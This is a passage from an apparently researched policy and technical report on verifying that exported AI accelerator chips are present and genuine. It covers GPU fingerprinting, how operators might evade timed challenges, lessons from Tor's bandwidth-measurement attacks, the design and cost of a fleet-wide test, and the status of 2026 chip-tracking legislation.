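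Two cards are a very small sample, and these two had different drivers. Part of the difference between them comes from which multiprocessors NVIDIA has switched off. The L40's chip has 144 multiprocessors, and NVIDIA switches off two on each card. There are 10,296 ways to choose those two, so if the map depended mainly on that choice, many cards in a large fleet would have nearly the same map. On a socketed H100, NVIDIA switches off 12 of 144, which allows far more patterns.

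### Signs of the model

Latency maps give better evidence of a chip's class than of its identity. When Alpay and Alpay made GPUs read from main memory instead of cache, an older V100 behaved as a single block. An H200 split into two groups of 66 multiprocessors, and reading across the divide took 31 extra cycles. A B200, which is two pieces of silicon joined together, split into two groups of 74, and reading across took 30 extra cycles. A latency map would therefore reveal a substitute from another generation, unless the operator could report the expected pattern instead of the measured one.

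Monfared and colleagues used rounding errors as a fingerprint in their memory test, but these also identify only the chip's model. Manufacturing differences affect how fast a circuit settles, not what it computes, so healthy chips of the same model produce the same digits when they run the same program with its operations in the same order.

Laor and colleagues found the same limit in existing browser fingerprinting methods that do not use timing. One such method, UniqueMachine, gave every PC in a set of identical machines the same computer fingerprint, and even failed to distinguish two sets whose hardware differed.

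Rounding could still strengthen a speed test. If the verifier sends a fresh seed and requires the exact digits an H100 would produce, a gaming card has to imitate the H100's rounding as well as match its speed. Imitating the rounding in software would usually slow the card down. But the test would probably not distinguish an H100 from an H200, since both use the same processor design and differ mainly in their memory.

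### Does a fingerprint stop a relay?

*CPU-Auth* (2026) describes hardware fingerprints as far more robust than software fingerprints against relays and cloning, but less secure than a dedicated security chip. Alpay and Alpay make a stronger claim about the relays that defeat network timing. They write that the fingerprint "closes that gap", because another machine would have a different latency map.

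A fixed map does not prove that the chip is present, because the operator can measure the map before sending the chip away and store it in the decoy. The recording will stay accurate because the map is stable. The decoy could also add a tenth of a cycle of random variation to make the readings look fresh. Alpay and Alpay put a summary of the measurements in a certificate protected by hashes, which anyone can check without a GPU. This check can detect later changes to the summary but cannot establish that a GPU produced it.

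The verifier also cannot time the individual memory reads from outside, because each takes well under a microsecond. It has to accept the times the machine under test reports.

With a fresh seed, the operator needs either the chip itself or a good enough model of it. Rührmair and colleagues' attacks on PUFs show how quickly a model can learn to predict a device's responses, and an H200 could produce almost 900,000 of Tee and Happel's fingerprints in a month as training examples. The model doesn't need to be perfect, since fingerprints vary between runs and the verifier has to accept a near match. Tee and Happel regard resistance to such modelling as an open question. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting functions, so that the operator cannot know which one comes next. The manufacturer would have to run them all before sale, which would give the operator a reason to obtain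 them early.

If nobody can build a good model of a chip's seeded fingerprint, the fingerprint works as well as a perfect physical unclonable function (PUF). It exposes any substitute, even an unregistered chip of the same model in the next rack. But it exposes a relay to the registered chip abroad only if the reply arrives late.

The fingerprint helps with timing because it rules out a faster helper such as a B200, so the operator can only speed up the registered chip. Tee and Happel warn about overclocking for this reason. In their test, saving 1% of 2.9 seconds gives the operator 29 milliseconds, enough for a relay of 2,900 kilometres in fibre. In the 150-millisecond race that Laor and colleagues ran on Intel graphics, the same 1% would allow a relay of only 150 kilometres. Overclocking might change the order of the race and spoil the fingerprint, but neither group reports testing this.

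A landmark could also divide Tee and Happel's test into 290 races of about 10 milliseconds, each with a new seed. Finishing a race 1% faster would then correspond to only 10 kilometres, and the allowance for network delay would matter much more. The verifier could still compare the combined results with the chip's record, although nobody has shown that such short races preserve the fingerprint.

Alpay and Alpay's location tests show how much the allowance depends on nearby landmarks. The tests placed a B200 within 44 kilometres, but a V100 with fewer landmarks nearby only within 270. For a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, the tightest limit was 3,168 kilometres, and the timing could not rule out Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay used the internet provider's registration to settle that machine's location, but a determined operator could route traffic through a provider in the right country.

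A verifier also has to make sure that the same chip runs both the fingerprint test and the speed test. If the tests are run separately, the operator can send the speed test to an unregistered H100 nearby and the fingerprint test to the registered one abroad. A tight time limit on the speed test would not prevent this if the fingerprint test had a loose one.

### Enrolment

A key identifies a chip for as long as the chip works, but each seed is safe to use only once. Five years of daily tests would need about 1,800 seeds. With eight registration runs for each seed, as in Tee and Happel's experiment, recording the fingerprints would take almost 12 hours per chip. Testing weekly would reduce this to less than two hours. Factories already test chips before shipping them, but even two more hours per chip would add considerable testing time for a million chips.

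The list of seeds has to stay secret, because an operator who obtained all 1,800 could run each once in about an hour and a half, load the answers into a decoy and export the chip. The verifier's database is therefore worth stealing, like a database of shared secret keys.

Chips already in data centres have to be enrolled on site. An unsupervised operator could enrol any chip under any serial number. An inspector could watch, but would have to make sure the machine was not passing the seeds to another chip.

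### Change over time

*Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists temperature, supply voltage and silicon ageing as factors that can change bits in a chip's PUF fingerprint. All three also affect the speed of ordinary circuits. Laor and colleagues saw no effect from temperature, but they tested only between 26.4 and 37°C and did not control the voltage. An accelerator under load runs much hotter. Alpay and Alpay's RTX 5090 was typically at 62°C.

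Software changes may matter as much as physical ones. A new driver can assign work to the multiprocessors differently, much as a new version of Chrome disrupted the browser fingerprint. The verifier could require a particular driver during the test, or the manufacturer could record fingerprints under several drivers and at several temperatures, as Tee and Happel suggest for environmental conditions. But the record would not cover drivers released after the chip was sold. Repairs that switch off faulty memory channels would probably alter a latency map too.

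Updating the recorded fingerprint after each change would keep genuine chips from failing the check, but it would also give the operator a chance to swap the chip and blame the new fingerprint on the driver. To prevent this, the verifier would want to measure the fingerprint immediately before and after the update, leaving no time for a swap in between.

### False matches in a large fleet

Tee and Happel's program had to choose the best match from 24 chips. In practice, a verifier would know which chip should answer and accept any fingerprint within a set distance of that chip's record. That distance has to be large enough to allow for noise and ageing, but the larger it is, the more other chips will fall within it.

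A test on 24 chips compares 276 pairs. Even if no pair were similar enough to confuse the verifier, and the pairs were independent, the true rate of such pairs could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an operator with 100 spare H200s would have a 63% chance of finding one that could stand in for a particular missing chip. The true rate may be thousands of times lower, but 24 chips are too few to establish that.

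With a false-match rate of one in a million, each chip in a fleet of a million would still have about one look-alike on average. An operator with 10,000 chips to search would have only a 1% chance of finding a look-alike for any one missing chip. More seeds would reduce the rate further if each gave independent evidence. They would help less if the similarity came from something permanent, such as the same multiprocessors being switched off, because two such chips might resemble each other on every seed.

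## What happened in networks that had to check claimed capacity?

No regulator seems to have used performance-bound challenges on AI chips yet, so nobody knows how operators would try to get around them. The Tor network has faced a similar problem for about twenty years, because it has to find out how much traffic its volunteers' machines can carry and some volunteers may have reasons to lie. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked private copies of the network, not from real attackers.

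Tor hides who is communicating with whom on the internet. A user's software sends traffic through three volunteer-run servers in a row, and each removes a layer of encryption. (Tor calls these servers relays, which is unrelated to relaying a challenge to a distant chip.) Anyone who runs both the first and the last server can match the traffic at the two ends and identify the user. An attacker therefore wants as many users as possible to choose its servers.

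### Taking the servers' word for it

Users' software favours fast servers in order to spread the load. In Tor's early years it relied on the bandwidth that each server reported for itself. If server i claimed bandwidth b_i, the software chose it with a probability of about

b_i / (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N)

where N is the number of servers. Nobody checked the claims.

Bauer, McCoy and colleagues (2007), in *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor*, showed how much an attacker could gain by lying about capacity. They built test networks of 40 and 60 honest servers, with a mix of speeds copied from the real Tor, and added a few malicious ones. Each malicious server could carry only 20 kilobytes per second but claimed 1.5 megabytes, or 75 times as much. In the larger network, six malicious servers supplied 0.76% of the bandwidth and claimed about 36%. They ended up at both ends of more than 46%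 of new users' connections, compared with 0.7% if users had chosen servers at random. Dropping connections also helped the attack. When a malicious server had no partner at the other end, it dropped the connection, so the user's software tried again with other servers.

Bauer and colleagues also registered 20 servers at a single internet address, and Tor has since limited each address to two servers. The researchers considered having trusted machines measure every server's bandwidth, but warned that such measurements would not detect a server that treated those machines differently from everyone else.

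### Measuring by download

Tor introduced such measurements anyway, with a program called TorFlow. A handful of trusted machines, the bandwidth authorities, downloaded files through each server and timed them. TorFlow then gave the server a weight, which determined how often users chose it:

weight = claimed bandwidth × (measured speed / average measured speed)

The formula still included the server's own claim, so doubling the claim doubled the weight, up to a cap. The measured speed was also easy to manipulate. Users' connections went through three servers but TorFlow's went through two, and the authorities' addresses were public, so a server could recognise a test, give the test all its bandwidth, and slow down or drop everyone else's traffic. According to *MirageFlow* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2024), *Trawling for Tor Hidden Services* (Biryukov, Pustogarov and Weinmann, 2013) used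 this method to inflate a server's bandwidth more than tenfold.

*PeerFlow* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) combined this trick with a false claim in a simulated network of 498 servers. The test server carried 22.5 megabytes per second and received 7% of the total weight when it was honest, but carried 0.2 megabytes per second and received 11% when it cheated. Cheating therefore got it 177 times as much weight per unit of bandwidth, mainly because it supplied so little. At that rate, an attacker with 1% of Tor's bandwidth could attract 64% of its connections. TorFlow also did not check that the downloaded files were correct, so a malicious server at the end of the connection could have sent back short fake files.

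Tor began replacing TorFlow in 2018 with the Simple Bandwidth Scanner (sbws), which Sendner and colleagues describe.

1. The authority connects through the server under test and then through a randomly chosen one that is at least twice as fast, so that the second server doesn't hold up the first.
2. It downloads part of a one-gigabyte file, and adjusts the size of the part until the download takes between 5 and 10 seconds.
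3. It downloads five parts of that size and records how long each takes.

This gives more careful measurements, but the connection still goes through two servers and comes from a public address. Other researchers had proposed using three servers, so that a test would look like ordinary traffic. Sendner and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these disguised tests. It used only the headers of five packets and the gaps between them, took less than half a millisecond, and scored above 99% on a measure that combines missed tests and false alarms.

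A verifier of AI chips would find it even harder to disguise its tests, because a performance-bound challenge requires a recognizably unusual computation. The verifier can keep only the timing of the challenge secret.

### One machine behind many names

Sendner and colleagues then showed that an attacker can multiply the gain by running many Tor servers on one machine. When an authority tests one of them, the machine drops the users' traffic on all the others and gives the test its full bandwidth, so each server in turn gets credit for the whole machine's bandwidth. This is the same trick as case D, in which one accelerator answers for many keys.

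In the researchers' private network, five servers sharing a virtual machine were each measured at 31 to 35 megabytes per second, so sharing the machine did not lower their measured speeds. One server alone had been measured at only about 25, a difference the researchers attributed to variation between measurements.

The trick fails when authorities test two of the servers at once, because the two then share the bandwidth. To find out how often this would happen, Sendner and colleagues examined three months of records from the real Tor network, where six authorities had to measure about 7,000 servers. The records showed only when each test ended, so the researchers estimated when it began.

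| Tor servers on one machine | Total credit, as a multiple of the machine's bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 28.0 |
| 120 | 92.5 |

Even with 120 servers in the group, 59% of the tests did not overlap with any other. Sendner and colleagues calculated that ten machines with 109 servers each could attract half of Tor's traffic. They also found groups of real Tor servers that shared an address and had been running for exactly the same length of time, including 178 run by one operator. These servers may well share machines, but that doesn't make them malicious, and the researchers could not tell whether any were cheating.

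In another version of the attack, a router recognises the test traffic and diverts it to a more powerful machine. Eighteen weak servers were together measured at 204 megabytes per second this way, although the machine handling the diverted traffic was limited to 50. For a verifier of AI chips, this is a relay. Diverting the traffic added only some overhead for the attacker, because the authorities measure how much data gets through, not how quickly a reply arrives.

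### Letting the servers measure each other

If servers can recognise a special test, one answer is to have no special test. In Snader and Borisov's *EigenSpeed*, every server records how fast its ordinary connections to other servers run. Let T_ij be server j's share of all the speeds that server i reports. Server j's rating v_j is then

v_j = v_1 T_1j + v_2 T_2j + … + v_N T_Nj

so a report counts for more if it comes from a highly rated server. The authorities start with equal ratings for a few trusted servers and repeat the calculation until the ratings settle. Google's PageRank rates web pages in much the same way.

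In a simulation of 1,000 servers, the correlation between ratings and true bandwidth was above 0.9 (on logarithmic scales) even in the worst case. Servers that colluded by claiming very fast connections with one another quadrupled their ratings. Snader and Borisov added a check for reports that differ too much from the consensus. The check caught seven of the ten colluders and left the rest with only a slight advantage.

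Johnson and colleagues found stronger attacks on EigenSpeed. Malicious servers could give good service only to the trusted servers and claim fast connections among themselves, which gave them 7 to 28 times the weight they deserved. With about 2% of the bandwidth, they could also get a fifth of the honest servers excluded by making them appear dishonest. Tor never adopted EigenSpeed, but for a different reason. According to the Tor Project's *Evaluate Active EigenSpeed/Hybrid Eigenspeed*, EigenSpeed could not measure fast servers.

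Johnson and colleagues' own system, PeerFlow, measures the bytes that servers exchange instead of the speed of their connections. For each server, the authorities discard the highest and lowest reports and combine the rest. If no servers are trusted and an attacker has at most 4% of the network's capacity, it can inflate its weight by a factor of less than 4.6. If trusted servers make up a fraction τ of the network, no attacker can inflate its weight by more than a factor of 2/τ, which is 10 when τ is 20%.

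PeerFlow is slow because each server adds random noise to its traffic counts to protect users' privacy, and the authorities have to wait until the real traffic is much larger than the noise. The servers that carry half of Tor's traffic would each take up to 28 hours to measure, and some of the slowest would take more than two weeks.

Both systems need a good number of honest servers, which a verifier of AI chips can't count on if one operator controls them all.

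### Thirty seconds at full load

*FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020) instead uses an undisguised test that tries to use all of a server's capacity.

1. A team of measuring machines opens 160 connections to the server. Together the machines can send at least 2.25 times as much data as they expect the server to handle.
2. For 30 seconds they send it random data as fast as they can. The server decrypts the data, as it would a user's, and sends it back.
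3. The machines keep a copy of about one in every 100,000 data cells and check that the server returned those correctly.
4. The server may continue to carry some users' traffic, up to 25% of the total, and reports how much it carried.
5. The authority adds up the traffic for each second and takes the median of the 30 totals.

The sparse checking works because the server has no information about which cells the machines kept. At one gigabit per second, the server handles about 7.3 million cells in 30 seconds. If it faked a tenth of them, it would escape detection about once in 1,500 tries. Opening random rows of a matrix product works for the same reason.

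The server can still lie about the users' traffic. Suppose it can carry 100 megabits per second. It drops all its users, spends the full 100 on the test, and reports that it carried another 33 for users. The authority credits it with 133. In general, if r is the share allowed for users' traffic, a server can inflate its capacity by a factor of

1 / (1 − r)

With r at 25%, that is 1.33. A verifier of AI chips would face the same problem if it let a chip continue other work during a challenge and relied on the operator's report of how much of the chip that work used. If the operator reported a quarter, a chip with three quarters of the required speed could pass.

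Traudt and colleagues tried the method over the internet from several countries. In 95% of the runs, the result was within 11% of the server's true capacity. In a simulation, three machines, each with a gigabit per second of bandwidth, measured the whole Tor network in five hours. The table uses their figures to compare the four systems. For EigenSpeed and PeerFlow, it assumes that 20% of the servers are trusted.

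| System | Who measures | Load on the server | Greatest inflation | Time for the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorFlow | Authorities | Test downloads | 177 times | 2 days |
| EigenSpeed | Other servers | Users' traffic | 21.5 times | 1 day |
| PeerFlow | Other servers | Users' traffic | 10 times | 14 days or more |
| FlashFlow | Measuring team | Full load for 30 seconds | 1.33 times | 5 hours |

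The figures for TorFlow and EigenSpeed come from attacks researchers tried, so a better attack might do more damage. The figures for PeerFlow and FlashFlow are calculated limits.

Testing at full load also corrects honest underreporting. A Tor server bases its claimed capacity on the most traffic it has recently carried, so a server that few people use reports too little. When Traudt and colleagues flooded each live Tor server with traffic for 20 seconds, the network's estimated capacity rose by about half. An accelerator's activity records would be misleading in the same way, because the records of an idle chip don't show how fast it can run.

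In FlashFlow, several authorities independently test each server at random times and use the median result. With five authorities, a server that had its full capacity for only a quarter of the day would get full credit about 10% of the time. Testing accelerators the same way would make it risky for an operator to rely on ones borrowed for a few hours.

FlashFlow's limit of 1.33 does not hold for many servers on one machine, since the authorities would usually test them at different times. Traudt and colleagues suggest testing suspected groups together and dividing the measured capacity among them. Sendner and colleagues object that a server can turn a measuring team away, so an attacker could keep its servers from ever being tested at the same time. A verifier of AI chips would have to count a refusal as a failure. Traudt and colleagues also concede that a server could pass every test while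 carrying no user traffic, and they leave detecting this to future work.

### What Tor uses now

Tor has not adopted FlashFlow. Traudt, Johnson and colleagues (2020) submitted it as a formal proposal, and the Tor Project's *Tor proposals by status* lists it as a draft, meaning it is incomplete and still open for discussion. According to the Tor Project's *Update to Proposal 316*, developers wanted every authority to run sbws first, because otherwise they could not tell which system had caused a fault. They also wanted trials on the live network, since the simulator leaves out some real problems, such as servers limited by their processors.

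*Proposal 316* (Traudt, 2020) responds to another objection, from the Tor developer Nick Mathewson, who worried that hostile measurers could use FlashFlow's heavy traffic to create patterns that would help them trace users. A data centre operator might reasonably raise a similar concern about a regulator's challenges, because a test that can take over most of a machine could be misused.

According to Sendner and colleagues, sbws had completely replaced TorFlow by 2024. The Tor Project has also written another scanner, onbasca, for its authorities. Under sbws, a server's weight still depends partly on what it reports about itself, seventeen years after Bauer and colleagues' attack. Tor's volunteers have discussed raising the limit of two servers per address, possibly to 32, to make better use of processors with many cores. This would help honest operators but also make it easier to put many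 servers on one machine.

### Marketplaces for GPUs

Online marketplaces that rent out other people's GPUs have a problem closer to a chip regulator's. A host earns more by listing an expensive accelerator, so it has a reason to pass off a cheap one as expensive, as in case E.

Akash, one such marketplace, has relied on human auditors to confirm what hardware its hosts have. Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* explains that manual checks are becoming difficult as the network grows, especially once software starts paying hosts automatically. Akash plans to use attestation from NVIDIA and Intel instead. At the time, the only GPUs this covered were H100s and H200s. Attestation would stop a host from simply typing in a false model name, but the check would again depend on the device key.

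Chutes's timed matrix test is closer to a performance-bound challenge, but outsiders can't judge how well it works without published error rates. For now, Tor's published attacks and measurements are much better evidence of how capacity checks fail.

### How accelerators differ from Tor servers

Some of Tor's difficulties would be smaller for a verifier of AI chips. Anyone can create a key for a new Tor server, so an attacker can have as many servers as they like. An accelerator's device key is valid only if the manufacturer issued it, so an operator who copies keys can make absent chips appear present but can't add chips that were never made.

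Accelerators are also much easier to test all at once. Each one creates its own work from a seed of a few bytes, so a verifier could challenge thousands of chips simultaneously over an ordinary connection. FlashFlow has to supply all the test traffic itself. The network it simulated had a total capacity of 608 gigabits per second, and testing all of it at once would require about 1,400 gigabits per second from the measuring machines, more than 450 times what the three machines had.

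A chip that works only for the tester is also less of a problem than a Tor server that does the same. The server is useless to Tor's users, whereas an H100 that sits idle between challenges wastes money but has not gone to a forbidden country. The verifier has to worry only if the chip leaves between tests or answers challenges for other chips.

Tor's experience offers almost no help, however, with checking which machine is answering or where it is. For Tor's purposes, it does not matter which machine carries the traffic, and Traudt and colleagues designed FlashFlow to give accurate results whatever the network delay. An operator who diverted the test to a faster machine on another continent would get full credit from FlashFlow, whereas a verifier of AI chips has to make the same diversion fail.

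## What would a complete test look like, and what would it cost?

A complete test could combine the fifty memory sweeps, a set of timed matrix products and random checks afterwards, with every chip at a site working at the same time. For example, an operator might have 10,000 socketed H100s in one data centre, 100 kilometres from the landmark and more than 2,500 kilometres from the nearest forbidden country.

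### One protocol, step by step

1. At the factory, the manufacturer registers the public half of each chip's device key and the exact version of the chip. The verifier times trusted chips of that version to set the limits. After installation, it sends each chip its own 60 gigabytes of data, generated from a secret, and the operator keeps them on a local disk.
2. The verifier draws the test times at random and keeps them secret until two minutes before each test. In those two minutes, each server copies its chips' datasets from disk into its own memory. Eight chips need 480 gigabytes, which takes 69 seconds from a drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second. The server then pauses its jobs, moves them off the chips and loads the datasets.
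3. The landmark sends every chip its own seed. Over a 10-gigabit connection, all 10,000 seeds leave within about a millisecond.
4. In the memory phase, each chip sweeps through its 60 gigabytes and returns a Merkle root of the results, and the landmark answers with the next seed. The landmark times each of the fifty 18-millisecond sweeps separately. With 5 milliseconds of slack, a helper can be at most 2,300 kilometres away.
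5. In the arithmetic phase, the chip multiplies two matrices of small whole numbers, each 16,384 entries wide, and returns a root for the product, again fifty times. Each product takes about 15 milliseconds, an eighth of the time for matrices twice as wide.
6. The chip signs a record of all 100 seeds and roots. The roots are its commitment, and the verifier accepts only those that reached the landmark before their deadlines.
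7. Later, the verifier opens 100 random threads from the sweeps and 100 random rows from the products. The chip doesn't have to store fifty products for this, because it can recompute any row that the verifier asks for.
8. If any chip fails, the verifier tests the whole data centre again within a few hours. A chip that fails three times gets an inspection.

The timed part lasts a little over 2 seconds, including about half a second of network delay. The retest in step 8 has to include every chip, or a spare accelerator in the building could answer for the one that failed.

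Some of these steps are routine, and others have only been proposed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that ping-based verification has worked in a trial with H100s, using Google cloud servers as landmarks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes using timing as the first check and requesting a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

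| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registering device keys | Demonstrated | NVIDIA certifies a key in each H100 |
| Secret, random test times | Laboratory only | Monfared and colleagues, one H100, waits of up to two minutes |
| Timing one chip from a landmark | Demonstrated | The H100 trial in Transformer |
| Challenging 10,000 chips at once | Untested | None |
| Memory phase | Laboratory only | The residency test on an H100; the fifty sweeps are untested |
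| Arithmetic phase | Laboratory only | Larger matrix products on an H100; the short rounds are untested |
| Commitment and random openings | Demonstrated | Proofs of storage, such as Filecoin's |
| Retests and inspections | Untested | Avellar's proposal |

Monfared and colleagues mention location checks as a possible use of their tests, but they did not design a protocol for such checks. The untried steps need a large fleet, so the natural next experiment is a trial in a cooperative data centre with some chips secretly removed.

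### What it would cost to test 10,000 chips

As with the converted bandwidth test, each chip should lose at most about a minute, nearly all of it spent moving data in and out. The table gives the cost of one weekly test.

| Item | Whole fleet, per test |
|---|---|
| Lost computing time | 167 GPU-hours, or 0.01% of the week |
| Electricity used by the chips | About 120 kilowatt-hours |
| Timed messages to and from the landmark | About 200 megabytes |
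| Opened rows and threads | About 66 gigabytes |
| Checking | About an hour and a half on one laptop |

The electricity figure assumes 700 watts per chip for the full minute. Little of this is an extra cost, since the chips would have used about as much electricity on their normal work. Sudden changes in power demand may be a bigger problem. When 10,000 chips start at once, their demand can jump by several megawatts within milliseconds, and it dips again whenever they wait for the next seed. Large training runs cause similar swings, but the operator would want to check that its power supply can handle them.

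Checking takes so little computation partly because the verifier can use the same second matrix for all 10,000 chips in a round, as long as each chip's first matrix is different. The verifier then multiplies the shared matrix by its random vector only once per round. Most of the hour and a half is spent regenerating pieces of the chips' separate datasets, which takes about half a second per chip.

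The lost time costs little. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years costs about 86 cents an hour, so the 167 lost hours cost about $140. The landmark costs more. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or about $480 a week. If this fleet had its own landmark, the lost time and the landmark would together cost about $3 per chip per year. The verifier would pay a single engineer more than these two items would cost for the whole fleet.

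The one-time setup would take more resources than a weekly test. The datasets would fill 600 terabytes of disk, and sending them would occupy a 10-gigabit connection for five and a half days. If the verifier also wanted Tee and Happel's fingerprints for five years of weekly tests, recording them would take 16,800 GPU-hours for the fleet, equal to 100 weeks of testing.

The one-minute estimate is the least certain figure. A large training job may need much longer to save its state, restart and repeat any lost steps. If each test took ten minutes from such a job, the loss would be 0.1% of the week. Retests would multiply that loss, since each one involves the whole fleet. Even so, a short weekly test disturbs customers less than constant monitoring would. In ten-minute trials by Monfared and colleagues, the continuous tests noticeably slowed the language models sharing the GPU.

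### How often to test

If the operator knew that tests came every Monday, it could lend a chip out from Tuesday to Sunday at no risk. Choosing a random moment in each calendar week is only slightly better, because once that week's test is over, the operator knows that the chip is free until the week ends. The safest schedule has no memory, so that a test is equally likely at any moment, however recent the last one was. If there are λ tests a week on average, a chip that is absent for t weeks misses at least one of them with probability

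1 − e^(−λt)

| Average frequency | Absent 1 day | Absent 7 days | Absent 30 days | Computing time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 63% | 99.9% | Practically certain | 0.07% |
| Weekly | 13% | 63% | 98.6% | 0.01% |
| Every 30 days | 3% | 21% | 63% | 0.002% |

A smuggled chip normally never comes back, so the verifier will eventually notice it is missing at any of these test frequencies. The verifier has a 95% chance of noticing within three weeks if tests are weekly, and within three months if they are monthly. Frequent testing mainly helps catch operators who lend out chips for a few days.

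The table's figures hold only if every test fails while the chip is absent. If the operator swaps in hardware that passes half the time, weekly tests catch a 30-day absence 88% of the time instead of 98.6%. If the substitute is an unregistered H100 in the same building, it passes every time, so more tests don't help.

By the time a test fails, the chip may already be in another country. The failure is still useful. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks help mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. Timing also gives little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored, Avellar notes, and smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. The verifier therefore needs to set a deadline for each exported chip to pass its first test.

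### Customers, faults and refusals

Many accelerators belong to cloud companies that rent them out, so the test interrupts a customer's work. An H100 can be split into as many as seven parts for different customers, each with its own share of the memory and arithmetic units. A test inside one part would measure only that part, so the operator has to stop every customer's work and undo the split before testing the whole chip.

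If a customer controls a whole GPU through a virtual machine, the operator may not be able to save the job properly without the customer's software. In confidential mode, the operator can't read the job's data, so the customer's software has to save it. Rental contracts could require the software to do this. Testing only between customers would be more convenient, but it would let the operator choose when to test, and some rentals last for months.

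Some chips will always be out of service for honest reasons. If each eight-GPU server averaged 719 hours between incidents, the better end of the range in Microsoft's cluster, 1,250 servers would have about 290 incidents a week. If each incident took a day to fix, about 3% of the chips would be missing from any test. The operator should have to report these chips before it knows when the next test is. The verifier also needs to limit how many chips can be reported and inspect a few of them, or the operator could list smuggled chips as broken.

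The three-failure rule makes it rare for a healthy chip to fail by chance. If 1% of healthy chips miss a limit because of some random delay, about 100 chips fail the first test, one fails the second, and a healthy chip fails all three only about once in two years. Chips that are permanently slow will keep failing, so after an inspection the verifier could give them their own limits. The retests also help an impostor a little, since one with a 5% chance of passing a single test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

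Refusing a test has to count as failing it. The verifier could let the operator postpone a few tests a year for urgent work. But each postponement gives a dishonest operator time to borrow chips, so a test should follow soon after each one.

### The law and the industry in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to order either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips that leave the country (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add it and two other China-related measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense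 Bill*). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed. The act was not yet law, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. The department would have up to a year to require a mechanism, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give operators time to move chips. The bill does not require a performance test, although the definition looks broad enough to allow one.

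The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's staff reportedly disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though he added that they never put it in writing. The disagreement is about location tracking, but "untested" would fairly describe a fleet-wide performance test.

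On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. It shows customers where their chips are, monitors the chips' health and checks their integrity cryptographically. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the software estimates location from server data and network delay. Neither report mentions a timed computation.

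NVIDIA has not announced a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software's attestation reportedly works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, which would leave out the H100.

CSET's October 2026 study did not recommend a performance test either. It recommended that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau initially accept any method that meets the study's four criteria, which so far only physical inspections and ping-based verification do. Tavenner's list of the five categories of method it reviewed does not include timed performance tests. These tests could still be added to ping-based verification, since the two would use the same landmarks and device keys.
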